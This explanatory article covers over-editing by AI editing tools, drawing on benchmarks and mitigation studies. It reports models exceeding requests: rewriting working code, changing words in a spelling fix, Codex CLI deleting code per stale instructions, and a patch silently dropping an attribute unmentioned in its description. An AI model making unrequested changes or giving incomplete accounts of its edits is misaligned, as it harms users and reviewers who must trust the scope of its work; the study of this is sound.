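# Designing AI editing tools that make small changes users can check

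## What a minimal edit is and what checking one involves

AI editing tools use a language model to change something a person has already written, such as an email, a contract, a source code file, or a table of records. They include grammar checkers, coding assistants, and ordinary chatbots when someone pastes in a draft and asks for corrections. Users usually want to keep most of the original text and have to check afterwards whether the tool kept it.

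Take a clause from a supply contract:

> The supplier shall deliver the goods within 30 days of recieving the order.

The user asks for a spelling correction. One word is wrong, so the right answer changes one word:

> The supplier shall deliver the goods within 30 days of receiving the order.

A tool might instead return this:

> The supplier will deliver the goods within 30 days after receiving the order.

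Suppose an editing tool corrects the spelling in a contract sentence but also changes "shall" to "will" and "of" to "after". The sentence reads well, but the parties agreed on the original words, and either change may alter the contract.

A *minimal edit* is the smallest change that fully carries out the user's request. If a tool is asked to fix spelling and leaves "recieving" uncorrected, it has changed too little to meet this definition. A minimal edit can be large. Changing the supplier's name in a forty-page contract, for example, may require edits on every page. *Over-editing* means changing more than the request requires, even if the result is correct.

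In code the gap between the two can be much wider. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks, type conversions and a routine for resampling a curve. Both repairs passed the same five tests, so running the tests doesn't reveal the difference.

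Papers on grammar correction call over-editing *overcorrection*. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, list its usual forms as synonym swaps, stylistic polishing and rephrased clauses in passages that had no errors. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) also counts stray chat, such as an opening remark before the corrected sentence, which is a nuisance if it ends up in a document such as a contract.

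### Correcting and rewriting are different jobs

Research on grammar correction has long separated minimal-edit correction from fluency correction. Minimal-edit correction repairs grammar, spelling and punctuation but keeps the writer's phrasing. Fluency correction may replace words and rebuild sentences to make the text sound native. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) includes a language learner's sentence that begins "I recommend you to practise any sport". A minimal corrector could remove only the word "to". A fluency rewriter might produce "I'd suggest taking up a sport", which is better English but replaces most of the learner's wording.

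Teachers want minimal edits because learners need to see which mistakes they made. Anyone editing text that other people have agreed to, signed or quoted also wants minimal edits, as do most programmers fixing a bug in code that otherwise works. Someone polishing a rough email in a second language probably wants a fluent rewrite. Zhu and colleagues leave redesigns and new features out of their study because those tasks call for broad rewrites.

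Over-editing is therefore a mismatch between the change and the request. "The supplier will deliver the goods within 30 days after receiving the order" would be a reasonable answer to "put this in plainer English". Many requests, such as "fix this paragraph", fall somewhere in between, so a tool needs a default. The smaller change seems better, because a user who wanted more can see that at once and ask again, whereas one who got too much has to find the extra changes first. Benchmarks for minimal correction also favor caution by scoring a wrong correction as worse than a missed error, as Staruch and colleagues explain.

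### Why a language model rewrites text it should leave alone

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example "So long and thanks for", where their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44. The software picks "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Repeating that step produces a sentence, a page or a program. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) describes language models as writing text once, from left to right.

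This loop has no step for leaving text in place. When the user pastes in the supplier clause, the model reads it as input and then normally writes out a complete new clause, starting from "The". The words that look untouched are ones the model has written again. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) illustrates the difference with the sentence "She walk to school". Regeneration outputs all of "She walks to school", while a localized edit outputs only the position of "walk" and the replacement "walks".

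When a model makes an edit by regenerating the whole text, most of its output is redundant. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) found that in three collections of text edits and bug fixes, 74–98% of the tokens in the correct answers were in lines that software could have copied straight from the input. Regenerating those lines takes extra time, and the model could change text that should have stayed the same.

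Copying usually works, because the original is in the prompt and the model gives its wording a high probability. But a long document gives the model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the software samples each token with a 99.99% chance of matching the original, independently of the others. A 5,000-token contract would then contain at least one difference about 39% of the time. Software that always takes the most probable token avoids these random errors, but it still departs from the original wherever the model ranks other wording higher. For example, after "The supplier", the model might rank "will" above "shall".

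Training also contributes to overcorrection. Staruch and colleagues attribute it to next-token training combined with the flexibility models gain from being trained to follow instructions, which together favour fluent output. Rewards can make it worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) describes a code-repair model that was rewarded only for correct repairs. As training went on, more of its repairs were correct, but they also became much larger because the model learned to get programs working by rewriting them heavily.

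All of this is avoidable. Robinson and Diab both built experimental models that return editing operations, and a developer can ask an ordinary model to return only the passage that changes. These approaches can fail in other ways, such as putting a correct replacement in the wrong place.

### Diffs, hunks and edit distance

Without help, a user who receives a new draft has to compare it with the old one by eye. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) surveyed 64 professionals. Most said they worked the model's suggestions into their own draft by hand, which requires this comparison. Another 17% said they copied over the entire new version.

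A *diff* is a computed list of the differences between two versions of a text or file. The standard program for making one is also called diff. According to its GNU manual, the program looks for runs of lines that both files share and groups the differing lines between those runs into *hunks*, so each hunk is one contiguous block of changes. Two identical files produce no hunks, and two files with no lines in common produce a single large one.

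Two files can have more than one correct diff. The manual's example is a file with the lines a, b, c and another with c, b, a. If the program matches c, the diff deletes a and b above it and adds b and a below it. If it matches b, the diff replaces a with c above it and c with a below it. The program is designed to produce small hunks but takes shortcuts to save time, so the number of hunks depends on both the edit and the program.

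The unit of comparison matters more for prose. The supplier clause fits on one line, so a line-based diff shows one line removed and one line added for the minimal edit, and exactly the same for the over-edited version. The reader still has to hunt for the difference inside the line. A word-level diff of the over-edited version does the hunting (brackets mark removals, braces additions):

```
The supplier [-shall-]{+will+} deliver the goods within
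30 days [-of-]{+after+} [-recieving-]{+receiving+} the order.
```

*Edit distance* measures how much two texts differ. Jurafsky's *Minimum Edit Distance* defines it as the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The minimal edit to the supplier clause has a distance of 1 word or 2 characters, and the over-edited version has a distance of 3 words or 9 characters.

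Edit distance measures only the size of a change. If a tool changed "30 days" to "90 days", the distance would be one character, half that of the spelling correction, but the supplier would have three times as long to deliver. A low edit distance is good evidence that a tool left most of the text alone, but it is little help in judging whether the change it made is safe.

### What the reviewer has to find out

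Someone checking an edit needs to know whether the tool carried out the request, whether anything else changed, and whether the new content is true. People tend to merge these questions into "does it look right?", but the over-edited clause looks right even though the tool changed more than it was asked to.

A complete diff shows the user whether the tool changed anything beyond the requested edit. Anything not in the diff is the same as before, so the user can skip it. To be complete, the diff must include changes that aren't visible. Comparing only the displayed values in a spreadsheet, for example, would miss a formula that the tool had replaced with its current result. The diff also has to come from software that compares the two versions, because a model's own statement that it corrected one spelling mistake is generated text and could be wrong.

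A diff only partly helps a user check whether the tool did what was asked. It shows that "recieving" became "receiving", but not that the tool missed a misspelling on page 12, because nothing changed there. To find that misspelling, the user must read the unchanged text or run a spelling checker over it.

Factual accuracy is even harder to check from a diff. A spelling correction adds no facts, but if the user asks the tool to add a supplier's registered address, the diff will show the new address without showing whether it is correct. Laban and colleagues checked 200 documents from an email-editing experiment and found minor factual errors in 28% and major ones in 12%. Their editing tool therefore flags suggestions that add new information and offers web searches to check them.

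### Silent changes in contracts, code and records

Lawyers disagree about how much swapping "will" for "shall" matters. Mallesons' *What is the difference between shall will and must* (2026) recommends "must" for obligations and treats "will" and "shall" as ambiguous. JD Supra's *No obligation imposed by use of shall* discusses a dispute over a clause on referring insurance claims, in which the court relied on context to read "shall" as a statement of future intention. Adams Drafting's *Revisiting Use of "Shall" in Contract Drafting* would keep "will" for future contingencies, such as an agreement that will terminate if a share price falls, while Bryan Garner, an authority on legal writing, recommends "will" for obligations.

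The swap could be harmless, but in a contract that uses "shall" for every other duty, it leaves one duty with a different verb, and the supplier's lawyer can argue that the parties intended a different meaning.

Small words about time cause similar trouble. Travers Smith's *Avoiding an Abu Qatada situation* recounts a dispute over whether the cleric Abu Qatada had appealed against deportation in time. The answer depended on the word "from" in a three-month limit that ran "from the date of the judgment". The Home Office counted the day of the judgment itself. Adams, in *Within 30 Days Prior To*, notes that California courts read "within X days prior to" as "at least X days prior to" when it appears in an option to renew a lease. A user who asks a tool to fix spelling has not authorized it to choose between such phrases.

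The code example is a Linux kernel patch that a language model wrote in full and that the developer Sasha Levin reviewed, tested and submitted (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). The patch moved the `event_hash` table to a different programming interface. After it was in the kernel, a reader of Corbet's article noticed that the new definition had lost the attribute `__read_mostly`, a performance hint about where to place the data in memory. The patch's description did not mention the removal, and Levin replied that he had missed it too. The maintainer who accepted the patch wrote that he had overlooked the removal because he thought Levin had written the code, and that Levin would not have dropped the attribute without saying so (nevets, 2025, *ReviewGPT*).

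The damage was slight, and another reader thought the table might be better without the hint. Still, two expert reviewers missed the change, even though the diff showed both the old line and the new one. A complete diff lets people see every change, but only experiments can establish how often they notice one.

Even a helpful correction can do harm when the text is a record. Staruch and colleagues were preparing collections of learners' sentences paired with human annotators' corrections, and the text had stray spaces around its punctuation. They told a Llama model to fix only the spacing. It also changed the wording in 6–8% of the entries. They checked 284 of these entries from each of three collections. Between 72% and 81% of the changes fixed real mistakes that the annotators had missed, and about 10–13% were wrong.

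The collections were supposed to record what the annotators had written, and the altered entries no longer did, though the result was decent as proofreading. Models trained on collections that included the altered entries also made freer corrections. The researchers could count and label the changes to the entries because they still had the originals to compare against.

### The order of the design decisions

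Anyone building or assessing an editing tool has several decisions to make, and it helps to order them so that each leaves less for the next to address. Measurement comes first, because nobody can tell whether a remedy works without counting unrequested changes. Next come prompts and training that make the model change less.

The developer next picks an edit format, the form in which the model returns its change, and decides whether to constrain the output so that unchanged text has to match the original exactly. The developer then limits which parts of a document an edit may touch and adds automatic checks to enforce those limits. A person reviews the edits that pass, so the developer has to choose how to display them and find out what people catch in such displays before deciding how much checking to ask of them. Finally, documents that go through dozens of edits need separate treatment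 because losses too small to matter in one round can accumulate.

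## Measuring how much a tool changes beyond the request

A diff shows how much a tool changed, but not which changes the user asked for. To tell, an assessor has to know the smallest edit that would fulfill the request, and nobody knows that for most real requests. If ten editors tidied the same paragraph, they would produce ten different versions, most of them defensible.

One way to measure over-editing is to plant a small fault in a correct text and ask the tool to repair it. The minimal edit reverses the fault, and any other change may be over-editing. To test a contract editor, for example, someone could misspell "receiving" in a signed contract and ask for a spelling correction. For mechanical requests, such as replacing a supplier's name throughout a contract, a script can make the change, and its output serves as the reference for a tool given the same request in words. Neither method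 works for a request like "make this clearer", which has no single right answer.

An even simpler test gives the tool nothing to fix. If a spelling corrector receives a page with no misspellings, every change it makes is an over-edit. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) reports a similar test of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run programs in a loop. The agents worked on code that was already clean. On a set of algorithm programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 8.2 times as many lines as the code originally had before it first stopped, and GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many. A figure above 1 means that the agent added lines or reworked the same ones repeatedly. On larger Java homework projects, the figures ranged from 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.88 for GPT-5.4. The agents had some licence to make changes because the study concerns refactoring, which means restructuring code without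 altering what it does, but 31 times the original number of lines is still a lot.

### A benchmark of planted faults

Zhu and colleagues planted faults in 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A script altered each reference solution in one or two places, using a fixed list of fault types such as turning `<` into `<=`, running a loop one step too far, flipping a sort order or replacing a mean with a median. The researchers kept a faulty program only if it failed the original tests. They used a script rather than a language model so that they would know exactly how small each repair was.

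The functions are short, with about 10 lines of executable code on average and 34 at most. Half the repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

Each model received the task description, the faulty function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." A repair passes if the repaired program passes all of the task's tests. For passing repairs, the researchers then computed the excess edit distance:

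E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the faulty code, G is the known repair, and M is the model's output. The function d is the edit distance between two texts, counted in tokens and divided by the token count of the longer one. E is zero when the model's edit is the same size as the known repair, and positive when it is larger.

Because d counts tokens instead of characters, renaming a variable has the same effect on d whether the new name is long or short. The researchers also strip comments and formatting before comparing, so a model can reindent a function or delete every comment without penalty. A maintainer might mind the deleted comments more than the reindentation.

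The same calculation works on the supplier clause, using words as the tokens. The minimal edit changes one of the clause's 13 words, so d(G, C) is 1/13. The over-edited version changes three, so d(M, C) is 3/13. The excess is 2/13, or about 0.15.

Only passing repairs should count. Otherwise, a tool that left the clause unchanged would score better than the minimal edit, with an excess of −1/13, because it did less than the user asked.

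### Precision, recall and F0.5

Grammar-correction research usually scores edits one by one. *Precision* is the share of the tool's edits that match the reference correction, and *recall* is the share of the reference edits that the tool made. One of the three edits in the over-edited clause was right, so precision is 1/3. The tool fixed the only misspelling, so recall is 1.

To rank tools, researchers combine the two numbers P and R into one score:

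F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting β = 1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Evaluations of grammar correction generally use β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, and the resulting score is called F0.5. The over-edited clause has an F0.5 of (1.25 × 1/3) / (0.25 × 1/3 + 1), or about 0.38, compared with 0.50 when β = 1.

The weighting matters most when two tools fail in opposite ways. Suppose one tool has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and a second has the reverse. With β = 1, both score 0.64. F0.5 gives the first tool 0.78 and the second 0.55 because it weights precision more heavily than recall.

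Cautious tools are preferred in grammar correction because their mistakes do writers less harm. If a tool misses a misspelling, the sentence is no worse than before, and a second pass may still find the error. A wrong correction damages a sentence that was fine and that the writer has no particular reason to reread. The harm is greater for language learners, who may take the correction as a rule.

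Here are four possible responses to the request to correct the spelling of the supplier clause:

| What the tool did | Words changed | Excess | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected "recieving" only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also changed "shall" to "will" and "of" to "after" | 3 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Corrected "recieving" and changed "30" to "90" | 2 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.56 |
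| Changed nothing | 0 | −0.08 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Excess distance and F0.5 diverge as documents get longer. If the clause sat in a 1,300-word contract and the tool made the same three edits, excess distance would fall from 0.15 to 0.0015, while F0.5 would stay at 0.38. Excess distance is fine for comparing tools on the same set of short functions. For long documents, precision or a count of unrequested changes better reflects what the user must deal with.

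Precision is reliable only when the reference is complete. Staruch and colleagues found that a model corrected real mistakes that human annotators had missed. Scoring against those annotations would have counted each of these corrections as wrong. Planted faults largely avoid this problem because the text was correct, or at least passed its tests, before the faults were added.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) adapted precision and recall to code. They had language models write bugs, kept only those that made the program fail its tests, and put up to four separate one-line bugs into a program. Precision is the share of the tested model's edited lines that went into successful fixes, with an allowance of up to two extra lines per bug. Recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed. To check each fix, their software applies the model's edit for that bug to a program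 in which every other bug has its reference repair, then runs the tests. A model that fixes two of three bugs therefore gets credit for two, whereas an ordinary test run would fail.

### What models do by default

Zhu and colleagues ran their benchmark in 50 settings, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. (Reasoning here means that the model writes out working notes before its answer.) The average excess was 0.195. The table gives ten of the more recent models:

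| Model | Repairs that pass, reasoning off | Excess, reasoning off | Excess, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.101 | 0.094 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.0% | 0.106 | 0.145 |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.8% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.097 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.145 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 0.265 |
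| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 0.395 |

GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. For the benchmark's average function, which has about 110 tokens, that means roughly 33 unnecessary token changes by GPT-5.5 and 8 by Claude Opus 4.7, or more if the model also made the function longer.

Models differed widely on the off-by-one bug for which GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines. The researchers gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among models that repaired it every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Some newer releases inserted more lines than the models they replaced.

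Reasoning made little difference. It lowered the excess for six of the ten models in the table, mostly by small amounts, and raised it for four. Model size doesn't reliably predict the excess either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, which runs from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion to 0.127 at 32 billion.

The wording of the request may have inflated these figures, since "fix and complete my function" implies that something is missing. Asking the model to keep the original code lowered the average excess by about a third. The default figures are still informative because users often write requests this loose.

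Zhu and colleagues emphasize that a good pass rate can hide large edits. That's true of GPT-5.5, but in the table the models that pass more tests also tend to over-edit less, possibly because every unnecessary change is another chance to break something. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Chai and colleagues tested some of the same models on longer bugs, including some in large repositories. GPT-5.5 passed the tests 84% of the time with a precision of 61%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76% of the time with a precision of 78%. Claude Opus 4.7 edited more precisely than GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks, but it repaired more programs only on Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

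The difference between passing tests and making precise edits is even clearer on their one-line bugs. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests at almost the same rate, 76%, but precision was 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asked for minimal edits, so these results don't show how the models edit by default. The researchers also removed the examples that most of their nine models handled perfectly, which lowers all the scores. Giving models three attempts, with or without test results, raised the pass rate but generally not the precision.

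### What the extra changes consist of

Zhu and colleagues also sorted the largest over-edits by type. They had GPT-5.5 label 530 passing repairs from five models, where each repair had an excess of at least 0.5. One repair can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type of over-edit | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | The repair needed one corrected condition. GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing and handling for several other kinds of input |
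| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | The repair needed a corrected check for empty input. DeepSeek V3.2 replaced the counting code with its own loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 wrote CPU measurements as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | The repair needed two corrected numbers. DeepSeek V3.2 also gave the plot a legend, a grid and lines for the mean |
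| Backup resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added a built-in list of common words in case the normal one was unavailable |

The third row is the most worrying. Extra checks and a decorated plot waste a reviewer's time, but changing the CPU file's format will break a program that reads it one line at a time, and the function's own tests still passed after that change. This row is also the least certain, because five models that independently labeled a sample agreed only moderately on this type but well on the other four.

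GPT-5.5 labeled some of its own repairs. Without those repairs, the share for extra checks falls from 64% to 53%, and rewritten data flow becomes the most common type.

The size of an over-edit depends partly on the kind of bug. Bugs in the limits of a list slice, such as `x[a:b]`, produced the largest average excess, 0.353, even though models repaired 87% of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model treats such a one-token bug as a sign that the surrounding code is unsafe and rewrites it.

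### Editing code that another model wrote

All of these benchmarks hold the author of the original text fixed. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) varied the author in *CROCODIL*. They collected changes that developers had made to functions in Rust, a programming language, and had five models each write a version of the function as it stood before the change. Each model then made the developer's change to all five versions, including its own.

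The four models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.5 35B, GPT-OSS 20B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3.1 32B) usually made larger edits to other models' code than to their own. They did so in 14 of 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Qwen had the biggest gap, averaging 0.24 on its own code and 0.38 on Olmo3 7B's, on a scale where 0 is the smallest edit that any of the five models made to a function and 1 is the largest. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, showed little difference.

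These results call for caution because the models could not all write working versions of the same functions. Olmo3 7B supplied only 79 usable functions, while Qwen supplied 603. A model's edits to its own code and its edits to another model's code therefore come partly from different tasks. The study also measured the whole edit rather than the part beyond what was needed, because nobody knew the minimal edit for each version, and some code may need a larger change.

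If the effect is real, a benchmark in which models edit their own output would make them look more restrained than they are in normal use, because an editing tool mostly works on text that it did not write. Zhong and colleagues did not compare edits to model-written code with edits to human-written code, which is the comparison most users would care about.

### Whether the scores match people's judgment

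A low excess distance is useful only if people find such edits easier to check. Zhu and colleagues showed 100 pairs of repairs to three developers, each with five to ten years of experience. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same faulty program and passed its tests, and the developers did not know which model had written each one. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original.

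When a clear majority of developers preferred one repair, they chose the one with the lower excess 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness. The researchers also measured how many branches and nested blocks each repair added, but that measure matched the majority's choice only 73% of the time for ease of review and 69% for faithfulness. The sample is small and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers, but agreement this high is unlikely to be due to chance.

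Chai and colleagues ran a similar check on their precision score. Experienced Python programmers rated how targeted the repairs were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the precision score.

A high excess is less reliable for judging a single edit. In a separate audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary changes in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide about four. Excluding the undecided cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes. The score therefore works well for comparing models over hundreds of repairs, but if a tool automatically rejected every large edit, about one in six of the edits it rejected would be good.

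The choice of distance measure also affects which edit counts as smaller. CodeBLEU, a common similarity score for code, rewards long runs of matching text. In one case, o4-mini fixed the bugs and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU rated GPT-4.1's edit as smaller because the renaming broke up more of the matching runs. Token distance rated o4-mini's edit as smaller, which is surely right.

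### What size misses

In the table of responses to the supplier clause, the tool that changed "30" to "90" scored better on both excess and F0.5 than the tool that changed "shall" and "of". Most suppliers would rank the second tool higher. Like plain edit distance, both scores don't account for the effect of a change.

Code has the same problem. About half of the programs in Zhu's benchmark differ from a correct program by a single token, and every one of those fails its tests. If a model made an unrequested change of that size in code the tests didn't cover, its excess would be close to zero.

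*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023), a set of 105 handwritten editing problems, included an early attempt to measure something other than the size of an edit. Its ExcessCode score is the share of changed lines that the tests never run, averaged over successful edits. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.47. These appear to be percentages, since some models scored above 1. The rationale is that code the tests don't run is probably code nobody asked for. But tests also run plenty of unnecessary code. If a model rewrites a working loop, the tests run the new loop and the score stays at zero.

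In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) use software to revert each hunk of a finished edit on its own and rerun the tests. The hunk was needed if the tests fail, and unneeded, as far as the tests can show, if they still pass.

The same procedure works on the supplier clause, with a spelling checker as the test. Restoring "recieving" causes a spelling error, so the edit needed that change. Restoring "shall" causes no error, so the change to "will" was unneeded. The change between "30" and "90" was also unneeded, because the test doesn't depend on the size of a change.

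Goel and colleagues applied this to 7,660 successful edits by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, all newer than the models in Zhu's study. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems in Python repositories, and the rest came from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five languages. The tasks have no known minimal edits, so the researchers graded the human developers' fixes in the same way for comparison.

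On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but the ratio fell to 0.86 when the researchers counted only code. Of the extra edits, 61% were to test files and 13% were to documentation. An unrequested test strictly goes beyond the request, but many maintainers expect a fix to come with one, so whether it counts as an over-edit depends on the project.

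On average, 11% of the code hunks in a model's edit were unneeded, compared with 14% in the developers' edits. The models look slightly better by this measure, but it depends on how much the tests cover. The researchers therefore had a model write small scripts that called the changed code with and without each unneeded hunk. The behavior differed in 89% of cases. In 36%, the hunk did the same thing as the developer's fix, which suggests that it was useful and the tests were too weak to show it. In 45%, it changed something that the developer's fix had left alone.

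Counting the useful hunks as needed lowers the unneeded share to about 7.5% for the models and 3% for the developers, reversing the comparison. But this count favors the developers because a developer's change always matches the developer's own fix. The study doesn't settle whether models or people over-edit more, but it shows that recent models still make unrequested changes to behavior in edits that pass every test.

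Apart from three Gemini Flash models, the newer models differed less than those in Zhu's study. On SWE-bench Verified, the unneeded share was about 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 and 11% for GPT-6 Astra, but 21% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash and 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The wide gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in that study did not appear here, but the tasks and the measure are so different that this is weak evidence of improvement. The number of tasks a model solved was unrelated to its unneeded share on SWE-bench Verified, and on DeepSWE the models that solved more tasks left more unneeded code.

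Goel and colleagues also tested how well their method and hunk size each predicted which hunks fell outside every function the developer had touched. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, their method scored 0.72 and hunk size scored 0.48. This is consistent with Zhu's result that developers prefer repairs with low excess, because Zhu compares whole repairs of the same small bug after subtracting the known minimum. In a large edit with no known minimum, a short hunk may be a mistake even when a long one is the feature the user wanted.

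Removing changes one at a time can miss unrequested changes when one depends on another. If a model adds an unrequested function and a call to it in another file, removing the function alone breaks the program, so the function counts as needed. The method also requires a test of whether the edit still fulfils the request. A spelling checker is adequate for a spelling request, but no comparable test exists for "shorten this clause", so an assessor would have to rely on edit size and human readers.

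## Making the model change less

The cheapest way to reduce over-editing is to tell the model to change only what the user asked for, which adds a few words to each request. Generating several answers and keeping only the changes they agree on multiplies the cost of every request. Training the model to edit less requires prepared examples and specialized hardware, but the trained model costs about the same to run as before. These methods make unrequested changes less likely but can't rule them out unless software copies the unchanged text instead of having the model reproduce it.

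### Asking the model to keep the original

Zhu and colleagues ran every model on their planted faults twice. The second time, they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request to fix the function. The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, which for the benchmark's average function means about 14 unnecessary token changes instead of 21. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points.

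The excess fell in all 50 settings, but by very different amounts. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159, which is still twice what Claude Opus 4.7 scored without the clause. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, it fell only from 0.327 to 0.285. A developer who can choose the model may reduce the excess more through that choice than through the prompt.

Stronger wording had a larger effect on Qwen3-14B, the one model on which the researchers compared several versions:

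| Instruction | Repairs that pass | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the function | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a three-line budget | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The three-line budget suits this benchmark unusually well because no planted fault needs more than two lines. A bug that needs ten lines could not be fixed within that budget. The instruction "Make the smallest possible patch" looks like the safer default.

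Prompting had much less effect when Zhong and colleagues gave Olmo3 7B a detailed list of things to leave alone, including control flow, variable names and error-handling style. The functions it edited had been written by five models. Its edits became slightly smaller on code from three of them and larger on code from the other two. Olmo3 7B is a small model that failed most of these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models. But because the effect varied, developers should measure how a preservation prompt affects the model they use.

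Instructions can also cause over-editing. Coding agents often read a file of project instructions, such as AGENTS.md, which may no longer match the code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on projects where the two conflicted. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, rewrote existing code to match the file. Those runs removed a median of 198 lines, and 17 of them then failed the project's original tests. Adding one sentence got the agents to follow the code, and Codex CLI then didn't rewrite existing code in any run. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, with or without the sentence.

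### Listing the edits that are allowed

The instruction "Make minimal edits" doesn't specify what counts as an error. Karpo and Chernodub tried to define this by listing 25 allowed kinds of grammar correction, such as fixing a wrong article or adding a missing comma, and forbidding all other changes. They added the list to a prompt that already banned rephrasing and gave eight worked examples. The list raised F0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the other five models, including GPT-5.4.

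The ban on rephrasing had a bigger effect. On Qwen3-8B, it raised precision from 0.45 to 0.56 and cut recall from 0.47 to 0.28, so the model made fewer unwanted changes but missed many more errors. Adding examples restored a little of the recall.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the prompt repeatedly, with some human guidance, and kept a revision only if it raised F0.5. The version tuned for Gemini replaced the 25 categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.783 on a standard test of learners' essays, close to the 0.787 of the best fine-tuned model, which Staruch and colleagues had trained for the task. But prompts this specific work poorly with other models. On a separate set of essays, the Gemini prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.51 to 0.24 because the model made almost no corrections.

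To save money, Karpo and Chernodub also put several sentences into one request, and they found that the models then edited less. As the batch grew from one sentence to 120, the share of sentences left unchanged rose from 34% to 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 44% to 81% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers suggest that a longer input leaves the model less attention for stylistic changes, but they did not test this explanation.

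Some of that restraint comes from missing errors. Staruch and colleagues count a mistake in about two-thirds of the sentences in this collection. If Qwen3-8B left 81% untouched, at least 48% of all the sentences had a mistake and got no correction. The strongest models had their best F0.5 at about 15 sentences per request, where the gain in precision still outweighed the loss in recall. The sentences were unrelated, so results may differ for batches of consecutive sentences from a real document.

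### Voting on each edit

When a model answers the same request several times, it tends to repeat the necessary corrections and vary the optional ones, because a misspelled word usually has one right spelling but a sentence can be rephrased in many ways. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* uses this difference to filter out optional edits without any training.

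Suppose a tool asks a model five times to correct the supplier clause. All five answers change "recieving" to "receiving". Two also change "shall" to "will", and another changes "of" to "after". The tool compares each answer with the original, splits the differences into separate edits and counts how many answers contain each one. It applies only the edits that appear in at least a chosen number of answers.

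| Edit | Votes out of five | Threshold of two | Threshold of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recieving" to "receiving" | 5 | applied | applied |
| "shall" to "will" | 2 | applied | discarded |
| "of" to "after" | 1 | discarded | discarded |

With a threshold of three, voting produces the minimal edit. It would do so even if all five answers contained an unwanted change, as long as no three contained the same one. Picking the best single answer wouldn't work in that case. Voting also removes stray chat, since the model rarely produces the same irrelevant sentence twice.

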